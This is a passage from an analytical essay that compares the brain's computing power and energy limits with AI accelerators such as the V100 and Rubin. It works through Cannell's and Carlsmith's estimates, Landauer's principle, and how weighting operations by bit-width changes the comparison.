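A 4-bit analog operation therefore needs 256 carriers, and an 8-bit one needs 65,536. The electron example and Murmann's converter show the same fourfold increase per bit. Cannell assigns each carrier about 0.1 electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so an operation takes about 4 attojoules at 4 bits and 1 femtojoule at 8. The noise-limited energy in Murmann's model is about 60 times higher at every bit-width, so Cannell's figure is closer to a physical minimum than to what engineers can build.

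For the whole brain, Cannell starts with 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses that each handle an event every two seconds on average, or 10¹⁴ events per second. He counts each event as one analog multiplication or a handful of operations (fewer than ten), and so claims that the brain does 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ low-to-medium precision multiply-adds per second. At 8 bits, these multiply-adds would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. He estimates that sending signals along the brain's wiring needs similar power, and concludes that the brain's actual power use, which he puts at about 10 watts, is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a brain of its size.

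This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits. At 4 bits, the same operations would need only 0.4 to 4 milliwatts, and synaptic arithmetic would no longer explain much of the brain's energy use. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because research suggests that artificial networks need about 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn, and because measurements in the hippocampus found about 5 bits. But by his formula, the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated would need only about 680 carriers, roughly a hundredth of the number for 8 bits.

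Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but he points out that a few precise ones could dominate the average energy. If one synapse in ten worked at 8 bits and the rest at 4, the 8-bit synapses would account for 97% of the minimum energy. The argument is valid, but the measurements in the previous section give little reason to think that a tenth of synapses are that precise.

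He also notes that about 10⁵ ions cross the receiving membrane during a typical synaptic event, close to the number the formula gives for 8 bits. But if a synapse needs only 680 carriers, it uses about 150 times as many as it needs. The match supports his model only if we already have another reason to accept 8 bits.

### Is a synaptic event a multiply-add?

Some critics find the conclusion implausible because a synaptic event releases thousands of neurotransmitter molecules and moves thousands of ions, which the cell must then pump back. They see this as redundancy that an efficient computer would avoid. Cannell replies that a synapse does far more than a one-bit AND operation, since it stores a weight, applies it to an incoming signal, amplifies the result and sometimes adjusts the weight. He estimates that equivalent digital circuitry would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more.

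The number of molecules is a poor guide to precision because the formula assumes that the carriers act independently, whereas a neuron releases neurotransmitter in packets of thousands of molecules. If a spike releases either one packet or none, the random variation comes from one yes-or-no event, however many molecules the packet contains. The extra molecules may make the signal strong enough to detect, but they can't give it thousands of distinguishable levels.

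Another objection is that even if a multiply-add approximates what a synapse does, it doesn't follow that the synapse performs one, let alone one with a definite bit-width. A chip's multiplier accepts any two numbers in its format and multiplies them to a known precision, whereas a synapse applies its own irregular, noisy function to a limited range of inputs. The approximation also doesn't show that the brain combines its operations efficiently. Researchers can remove many weights from an artificial network without changing its behaviour much, and the same may be true of removing neurons from a brain.

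Cannell accepts that real synapses are nonlinear and more complicated than multipliers, but argues that they still do about as much work as an analog multiplication. He adds that any comparison must assume something about what the brain computes. He also points out that nobody discounts a graphics card's FLOP/s when the network running on it uses the hardware inefficiently, for example by containing unnecessary weights or multiplying many numbers by zero.

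That reply is reasonable for a count of operations, because we can count synaptic events and chip multiplications without deciding how useful each one is. But we still don't know the bit-width of a synaptic event, since estimates for the synaptic weight range from about 1 to 5 bits. Cannell's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second can therefore be about right even if his 8-bit energy figure is much too high.

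### Landauer's principle

A more general limit comes from thermodynamics and doesn't require a model of the synapse. Resetting a memory cell to 0 erases a bit, because the cell ends up in the same state whether it held a 0 or a 1. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing this information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT × ln(2)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Hänninen, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier*, note that an experiment on a one-bit memory confirmed the principle in 2012. If the brain uses 20 watts, it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

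The limit on multiplications depends on how many bits each one erases. A multiplication loses information when different inputs give the same product. With unsigned 4-bit numbers, 31 of the 256 possible pairs have a product of zero. Recording which of these pairs was multiplied would take 5 bits, the theoretical minimum that Hänninen and colleagues give for a 4-bit multiplication. The same reasoning gives 9 bits for an 8-bit multiplication, so the minimum is close to the operand width. If an 8-bit multiplication erases 8 bits, 20 watts allows about 9 × 10²⁰ of them per second.

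Standard multipliers erase far more because they also discard information at intermediate steps. For example, when an AND gate outputs 0, the output doesn't show which of three possible input pairs the gate received. Hänninen and colleagues count about 140 such gates in a 4-bit multiplier and allow up to two lost bits for each, or about 280 erasures in total. They expect this number to grow with the square of operand width. An array multiplier has about eight gates for each pair of bits (one AND gate and seven in the full adder), so losing one bit per gate gives 8n² erasures for n-bit operands, or 128 at 4 bits. The table shows the maximum number of multiplications per second on 20 watts under each rule.

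| Bits erased per multiplication | 4-bit | 8-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 8.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 8n² | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.5 × 10¹⁷ |

Under the 8n² rule, the thermodynamic limit on multiplications per second is 64 times lower for a 32-bit multiplier than for a 4-bit one. Multiplying each limit by n² gives about 9 × 10²⁰ bit-operations per second at every width, so for standard digital circuits, product weighting follows from both the thermodynamic limit and the number of gates. Linear weighting would fit instead if a design could reach the theoretical minimum of about n erasures per multiplication.

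Real chips use far more energy than these limits require. A switch that used only the Landauer minimum would make errors about half the time, so reliable circuits need much more. *Enhancing Fundamental Energy Limits of Field Coupled Nanocomputing Circuits* (2018) puts the lowest possible energy for CMOS, the standard chip technology, at about 50 times Landauer's limit. Hänninen and colleagues expect even the last generation of CMOS to use about a thousand times the limit per switching event. In a 7-nanometre process, an 8-bit multiplication takes about 70 femtojoules, roughly 46,000 times the Landauer minimum for 512 erasures.

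As a rough estimate from these figures, digital would become more energy-efficient than analog between 5 and 6 bits in nearly ideal hardware, which is near the bottom of the crossover range for real circuits. An n-bit digital multiplier with 8n² erasures, each at 50 times the Landauer minimum, would use 10,000 times that minimum at 5 bits and 14,400 times at 6 bits. Cannell's analog operation would use about 5,500 times the minimum at 5 bits and 22,000 times at 6 bits.

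A circuit can avoid the Landauer limit by not erasing information. Hänninen and colleagues designed a 4-bit multiplier that keeps every intermediate result until it has the answer, then runs the calculation backwards to return to its starting state. In simulations, it used nearly a hundred times less power than the ordinary version at speeds up to 1 megahertz, but the advantage mostly disappeared above 20 to 30 megahertz. Almost all the saving came from recovering electrical energy, because the heat from erasing bits was insignificant at this scale.

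### From digital operations to the brain

The limits in the table apply to a machine that does standard digital multiplications on 20 watts. Carlsmith uses the brain's energy budget and Landauer's principle to set an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive. To apply the limit to the brain, we have to assume that a computer matching the brain's abilities would need no more operations than a 20-watt digital machine could perform in theory.

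Physics alone doesn't guarantee that the brain's energy budget limits how many digital operations are needed to reproduce what it does. A pendulum swinging in a near-vacuum erases almost no information, but a computer may need many multiplications to predict its position. If neurons used physical processes in a similar way, a digital computer might need more operations than the brain's energy budget would suggest. The comparison probably overstates the efficiency of neurons, which lose energy as heat at almost every step, but we can't infer from a large heat loss how many digital operations would do the same job.

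Carlsmith nevertheless thinks it unlikely that the brain's abilities require more computing power than this method allows. He finds some related arguments persuasive, including some that don't rely directly on Landauer's principle, and several experts he consulted were confident in them. His other methods also suggest lower numbers. He gives a probability of under 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. That threshold is close to the limit for 8-bit multiplications that each erase only 8 bits, and about 70 times higher than the limit for standard 8-bit multipliers.

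## What happens to the comparison under each weighting?

Carlsmith multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second for the whole brain. Many earlier estimates assumed higher rates, often around 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith prefers low rates mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. He cites the neuroscientist Peter Lennie's calculation that even 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

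He counts each event as one FLOP, because in the simplest model a spike just adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. He guesses that 8 bits would be adequate for this addition, which gives a simplest estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ 8-bit additions per second. After that he mostly omits the precision, except when he discusses the thermodynamic limits, and he gives no bit-width for his best-known figure, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

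AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* also gives no numerical precision for any of the published estimates it collects, which range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. In the first comment below the page, a reader asks whether they are in single or double precision (32 or 64 bits).

### The number formats behind the machines

Carlsmith compares the brain with NVIDIA's V100 chip (about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and $10,000) and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku (about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and $1 billion).

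An NVIDIA data sheet (2019) lists three peak rates for the V100: 7.8 trillion FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, 15.7 trillion with 32-bit numbers and 125 trillion on its tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying matrices. Only the tensor rate is close to 10¹⁴. HEXUS, a technology news site, described these tensor operations as mixed-precision multiply-accumulates, and NVIDIA's *The World’s Most Advanced Data Center GPU* labels its mixed-precision test as having 16-bit floating-point inputs and 32-bit floating-point computation. Fugaku's figure, by contrast, matches its 2020 score on Linpack, a benchmark that solves equations in 64-bit floating point.

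The comparison therefore mixes 8-bit additions in the brain, 16-bit multiplications in the V100 and 64-bit arithmetic in Fugaku. At the quoted prices, the V100 provides 25 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as Fugaku, but only about twice as many when both use 64-bit numbers. Both ratios are rough, since Fugaku's price includes development and its rate is a benchmark result rather than a peak. Fugaku could probably process 8-bit events at a higher rate than its 64-bit figure, because most hardware is faster with narrower numbers.

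Carlsmith's synaptic event is a single addition, or one FLOP, but a tensor core pairs every addition with a multiplication. To process an event, it multiplies the weight by 1 and then adds it, which takes a full multiply-accumulate (MAC), or two FLOPs. The V100's tensor cores can perform 125 trillion FLOP/s, so they can process at most 62.5 trillion events per second. Comparing FLOP/s directly overstates their speed at this task by a factor of two.

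In one method that AI Impacts describes, the estimate for the brain also depends on the machines' number format. The method multiplies an estimate of how quickly the brain sends signals between neurons by the ratio of computing speed to communication speed in eight supercomputers. This gives about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Quoting a machine's arithmetic rate in a narrower format doesn't change its communication speed. For machines like the V100, using the 16-bit rate instead of the 64-bit one would therefore raise both the ratio and the brain's estimated FLOP/s 16-fold.

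### One chip under every weighting

We can use NVIDIA's Rubin as an example of a current chip. NVIDIA lists peak rates of 0.13 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32, 4 × 10¹⁵ in FP16, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ in FP8 and 35 × 10¹⁵ in FP4. The number of MACs per second is half the FLOP/s figure in each format.

For the brain, the table uses the upper end of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁵ events per second, with three assumptions about bit-width:

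- A 1-bit spike and a 5-bit weight, which count as 5 under product weighting.
- A 5-bit signal, such as a firing rate, and a 5-bit weight, which count as 25.
- An 8-bit signal and an 8-bit weight, which count as 64.

Linear weighting uses the wider of the two operands, so it counts these events as 5, 5 and 8. Each number in the table is Rubin's total per second divided by the brain's. For example, Rubin performs 2 × 10¹⁵ FP16 MACs per second, and weighting each by 16 × 16 gives 5.12 × 10¹⁷. The brain's total is 5 × 10¹⁵ with a 1-bit spike and a 5-bit weight, so the ratio is 102.

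| Weighting | Bits per synaptic event | FP32 | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | any | 0.065 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 17.5 |
| Linear | 1 × 5 or 5 × 5 | 0.42 | 6.4 | 14 | 14 |
| Linear | 8 × 8 | 0.26 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Product, total widths | 1 × 5 | 13 | 102 | 112 | 56 |
| Product, total widths | 5 × 5 | 2.7 | 20 | 22 | 11 |
| Product, total widths | 8 × 8 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
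| Product, significand widths | 1 × 5 | 7.5 | 48 | 28 | 14 |
| Product, significand widths | 5 × 5 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Product, significand widths | 8 × 8 | 0.59 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

At the lower end of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ events per second, every ratio would be 100 times higher.

The same chip and the same number of synaptic events give ratios from 0.065 to 112. For FP8 and an 8 × 8 event, the unweighted count, linear weighting and product weighting by total width all give 8.8, because the chip's operation and the brain's event have the same width and the weights cancel. In every other case, weighting multiplies the unweighted ratio by the chip's weight per operation divided by the brain's weight per event. For FP16 and a 1 × 5 event, this factor is 256/5, or about 51, and it raises the ratio from 2 to 102. The factor measures how much wider the chip's operands are than the event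 requires, so the weighted ratio includes bits that the event doesn't use.

The rows for 5 × 5 events favor the brain, because conveying a firing rate takes several spikes. If 32 spike counts were equally common, one multiplication would take 15.5 events on average, so the 10¹⁵ events would amount to about 6.5 × 10¹³ multiplications. Carlsmith similarly suggests that firing rates need fewer than two FLOPs per spike.

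Weighting can reverse the result for the V100. If the brain processes 10¹⁵ events per second, the V100's tensor cores can process one-sixteenth as many. But under product weighting, with each brain event counted as 1 × 5 bits, the V100 performs 3.2 times as many bit-operations as the brain.

### Why a faster format can score lower

Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, performs 1.25 × 10¹⁵ MACs per second in FP16 and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ in FP8. Linear weighting gives 2 × 10¹⁶ for both formats. Product weighting by total width gives 3.2 × 10¹⁷ for FP16 and 1.6 × 10¹⁷ for FP8. Switching from FP16 to FP8 therefore doubles the chip's multiplications per second but halves its score under product weighting.

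The lower score is reasonable as a description of the multipliers. One FP16 multiplication has 121 one-bit products, while two FP8 multiplications have a total of 32, so the chip forms fewer one-bit products in FP8. But if the task needs only 8 bits, the user has lost nothing. Padding 5-bit weights to 16 bits would also raise the score, even though the extra bits would all be zeros and the number of multiplications would stay the same.

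The V100 has the same problem at larger widths. Going from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers doubles its rate and halves its product-weighted score. Going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers raises the rate eightfold, because the tensor cores take over, and the score returns almost exactly to its 64-bit level. By this measure, the V100 does almost exactly as much computing in 64-bit numbers as in 16-bit ones, even though it completes 16 times as many operations per second in 16 bits.

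If we weight by total width, Rubin's score rises by 9% from FP16 to FP8, because its rate increases 4.4-fold while the weight falls fourfold. The score falls by 42% if we weight by significand width, because that weight falls 7.6-fold. From FP8 to FP4, the rate only doubles, so the score falls by half under either weighting.

Counting the addition removes this last drop in score. If each product goes into a 32-bit sum and the addition counts as 32 bit-operations, an FP8 MAC counts as 64 + 32 = 96 and an FP4 MAC as 16 + 32 = 48. The weight halves as the rate doubles, so Rubin has the same score in both formats. The paradox comes partly from leaving out the adder, which doesn't shrink with the operands.

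### Logic performed and events runnable

Which of these ratios to use depends on what we want to know. To compare how much logic each system performs, we need to weight operations by bit-width. An engineer might do this when estimating the chip area or energy a machine would need for a given task.

For the brain, though, the answer is hypothetical. A weight of 25 or 64 describes the digital multiplier that could replace a synapse. The synapse itself is analog, and its resource use doesn't grow with the square of its precision. The table's weighted rows therefore compare the logic operations a chip performs with those a digital copy of the brain's synapses would need.

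The better measure of how many synaptic events a chip could run is its unweighted MAC rate in a format precise enough for the event. Wider operands don't let the chip run more events. A 16-bit multiplier that processes a 5-bit weight still processes one event at a time, and its extra bits are wasted unless the chip can split the multiplier into narrower ones. If it can, its listed rate for the narrower format already includes the gain.

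Rubin's FP8 format can give each of Bartol and colleagues' 26 synapse sizes its own value. Each size is about 17% larger than the one below, and together they cover a 60-fold range. In the E4M3 version of FP8, neighbouring values are at most 12.5% apart except very close to zero, and they cover a far wider range. FP4 has only seven magnitudes above zero, which is too few for 26 sizes but enough for the two sizes that Dorkenwald and colleagues found in the visual cortex.

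On these estimates, Rubin could run 8.75 × 10¹⁵ events per second if synapses have 26 sizes and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ if they have two, so even a large disagreement about synaptic precision changes the answer by only a factor of two. Synaptic precision matters much more if the brain's events are weighted by the product of widths, because the results under the table's three assumptions then differ almost thirteenfold.

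The result is less favourable to Rubin if "8 bits" means 256 evenly spaced levels. FP8 can't represent them all, because its significand is only four bits wide. INT8 can, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists only 250 trillion INT8 operations per second, enough for an eighth of 10¹⁵ events. FP16 can also represent all 256 levels exactly, and it is faster, at 2 × 10¹⁵ events per second. The best choice is therefore the fastest format that can represent the levels, which is usually but not always the narrowest. In FP16, Rubin could still run between 2 and 200 times as many events per second as the brain, depending on which end of Carlsmith's range we use.

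A neuron's voltage, which sums its inputs, may need finer steps than the weights do, but this doesn't require wider multiplications. The chip's accumulator is already much wider than the 6 or 7 bits Koch suggested for the voltage.

### Events that need more precision or more operations

If every event needed FP32, Rubin could run only 6.5 × 10¹³ per second. Matching 10¹⁵ events per second would take about 15 chips, though one chip would be more than enough for 10¹³. The result changes because Rubin has so few FP32 circuits. Its FP32 rate is 135 times lower than its FP8 rate, while product weighting by total width would give only a 16-fold difference.

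A few events that need high precision could therefore take up much of the chip's time. If 1% of events needed FP32 and the rest could use FP8, Rubin's overall rate would fall by 57%, but product weighting would increase the average event's weight by only 15%. If FP16 were precise enough for the exceptions, the rate would fall by only a quarter even if they made up 10% of events.

An event may also require several operations. Carlsmith's higher estimate uses 100 FLOPs per event, which gives a total of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He chose 100 partly to cover Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOPs for a synapse's 20-millisecond response.

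These extra operations could also need more bits. Suppose a response of 10 fades by 4% at each time step. After one step it should be 9.6, but the nearest FP8 values are 9 and 10, so it rounds back to 10 and the response never fades. FP16 has a value within 0.004 of 9.6, so the response can decrease. If each event took 40 multiplications of 16-bit numbers, it would count as 10,240 bit-operations under product weighting, compared with 5 for a 1-bit spike and a 5-bit weight. The unweighted count would rise only from 1 to 40.

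The comparison also depends on which of the chip's circuits perform these operations. Rubin's high rates are for multiplying matrices, but separate updates to each synapse would probably have to use its general-purpose circuits, which have a listed FP32 rate of 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that rate, Carlsmith's higher estimate would require between 8 and 770 chips, so the comparison would favour the brain across the whole range. One addition per event, by contrast, needs less than one chip.

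However, many of the extra operations may be avoidable. If the responses of all the synapses on a neuron faded at the same rate, a program could add them first and apply the fading once to the total. At a thousand time steps per second and two FLOPs per step, doing this for 10¹¹ neurons would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Real synapses differ in timing, so a neuron might need several such totals. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarize these responses fairly easily or leave them out.

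### What neurons do between spikes

Carlsmith separately estimates the compute needed to model what determines whether a neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but a synapse receives a spike only once every 1 to 10 seconds on average, while a simulation may update each neuron a thousand times per second. The higher update rate can make up for the smaller number of neurons.

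The compute needed to simulate the brain depends on the neuron model. The simplest one Carlsmith considers applies a single operation to each neuron's input every 10 milliseconds, or 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Eugene Izhikevich's model takes 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model, which represents several kinds of ion channel, takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

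Izhikevich's model shows why these operations may need more precision than a synaptic event. It calculates the change in voltage v by adding 0.04v², 5v, 140 and two other terms. At −65 millivolts, the first three terms are 169, −325 and 140, which add up to −16. In FP8 they round to 176, −320 and 144, which add up to 0. Rounding changes each term by only a few percent, but it eliminates the result because the large terms nearly cancel. FP16 can represent all three exactly. A programmer could reduce the problem by rearranging the equation, but we can't infer how many bits are needed to calculate a voltage's changes from how many are needed to store it.

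At the upper end of the range, the neurons account for 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, only slightly more than the 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. If half of these FLOPs are 16-bit multiplications, those multiplications alone count as 1.7 × 10¹⁷ bit-operations per second under product weighting, about 33 times the total for synaptic events weighted at 1 × 5. Giving synaptic events a low weight can make the neurons' calculations dominate the count, just as operations between layers can dominate the compute of a binary neural network.

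Neuron updates could also dominate the compute on a real chip. At Rubin's general-purpose FP32 rate, Izhikevich's model would need about ten chips and the Hodgkin-Huxley model more than 900, while a ninth of one chip could run 10¹⁵ synaptic events in FP8. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary. He also mentions the possibility of collecting the inputs over several time steps and then computing all the resulting spikes at once, which would reduce the number of updates.

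### Learning

For learning, Carlsmith's best guess is another 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event. Hebbian rules, which are among the simplest learning rules, strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two cells it connects, and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per change. Gradient descent, the usual learning method for artificial networks, would roughly double the compute needed to run the network.

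The precision is harder to estimate. Artificial networks need high-precision numbers mainly to update their weights, which they do rarely, whereas a synapse might change after every event. If each change took 5 FLOPs in FP32, handling 10¹⁵ events per second would take the general-purpose circuits of up to 38 Rubin chips. At 10¹³ events per second, less than half a chip would be enough.

Under product weighting, one 32-bit multiplication in such an update would count as much as 205 events with a 1-bit spike and a 5-bit weight. But it is uncertain whether the brain needs close to 32 bits to learn. Measured synapse sizes suggest that a synapse stores only about 1 to 5 bits, and random changes can preserve the average of many small steps, as stochastic rounding does. A synapse could, though, keep a more precise record in its chemistry that its size doesn't reflect.

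Infrequent changes would add much less to the count. Carlsmith suspects that building new receptors or ion channels takes more resources than transmitting a spike, which would limit how often the brain builds them. If so, learning may add very little to the total. He also cites Lennie's estimate that ordinary signalling uses more than half of the neocortex's energy. If energy use reflected the amount of computation, learning would less than double the count, though Carlsmith considers this inference naive.

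The estimate would be much higher if a model had to update every synapse at every time step, even when no spike arrived. At a thousand steps per second, each FLOP per synapse per step would add 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which would require roughly 770 to 7,700 Rubin chips at the general-purpose rate. Carlsmith considers this kind of change the most obvious way that learning could increase the compute budget.

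### Additions and silent synapses

Since a spike needs no real multiplication, we can instead count only the addition. With the 13-bit sum from the earlier example of 200 overlapping inputs, each event counts as 13 bit-operations. If we count the chip's additions, using a 32-bit accumulator, as well as its multiplications, Rubin performs 65 times as many bit-operations as the brain in both FP8 and FP4.

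This suggests that a different chip could run more events than Rubin, though it doesn't reverse the comparison or change how many events Rubin itself can run. An FP8 MAC with a 32-bit sum counts as 96 bit-operations, about seven times as many as a 13-bit addition, so a circuit built only to add synaptic weights could be much smaller. The saving for a whole chip would be less than sevenfold, because the chip would still need hardware to bring the weights to the adders.

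A more serious problem is that matrix hardware doesn't normally compute only when spikes arrive. If it advances the simulation in one-millisecond steps, it multiplies every weight by 0 or 1 at each step. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ MACs per second. At average firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, 99.9% to 99.99% of these multiplications are by zero.

It would take 11 to 114 Rubin chips to do all of them in FP8, or half as many in FP4. Carlsmith assumes in his count that the computer does no work at silent synapses. Some simulations already come close to this by updating neurons at every step but synapses only when spikes arrive. Carlsmith treats the inefficiency of existing hardware as an engineering problem and notes that some new chips skip multiplications by zero. This is reasonable for estimating what a computer would need in principle, but an ordinary matrix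 chip can't process events at its full listed rate if most of its inputs are zero.

### Storing the weights

Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough, which is a demanding assumption for existing chips. Storing 10¹⁴ weights at 5 bits each takes 62.5 terabytes. A Rubin chip has 0.288 terabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 217 chips. But at one event per synapse per second, the arithmetic in FP8 would use only about 1% of one chip's computing capacity.

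Moving the weights is less difficult than storing them. Reading 5 bits for each of 10¹⁴ events per second requires 62.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, slightly more than three times Rubin's 19.2 terabytes per second. This assumes that the chip reads only the weights it needs and wastes no bandwidth, which would be hard to achieve when spikes arrive at scattered synapses.

Both requirements grow linearly with the width of the weights. Going from 5 bits to 8 raises the number of chips needed for storage from 217 to 347. Linear weighting therefore describes the memory for the weights better than product weighting, even in a machine whose multipliers scale with the square of the width.

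A simulation also has to record which neurons each synapse connects, and this can take far more space than the weight. Carlsmith cites an estimate by John Fiala that allows 8 bits for a synapse's state and 120 bits to identify the synapse and the two neurons. At 128 bits per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would take 1,600 terabytes, or more than 5,500 Rubin chips, and reducing the state from 8 bits to 4 would save only 3%. More compact ways of recording the connections are possible. When Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.
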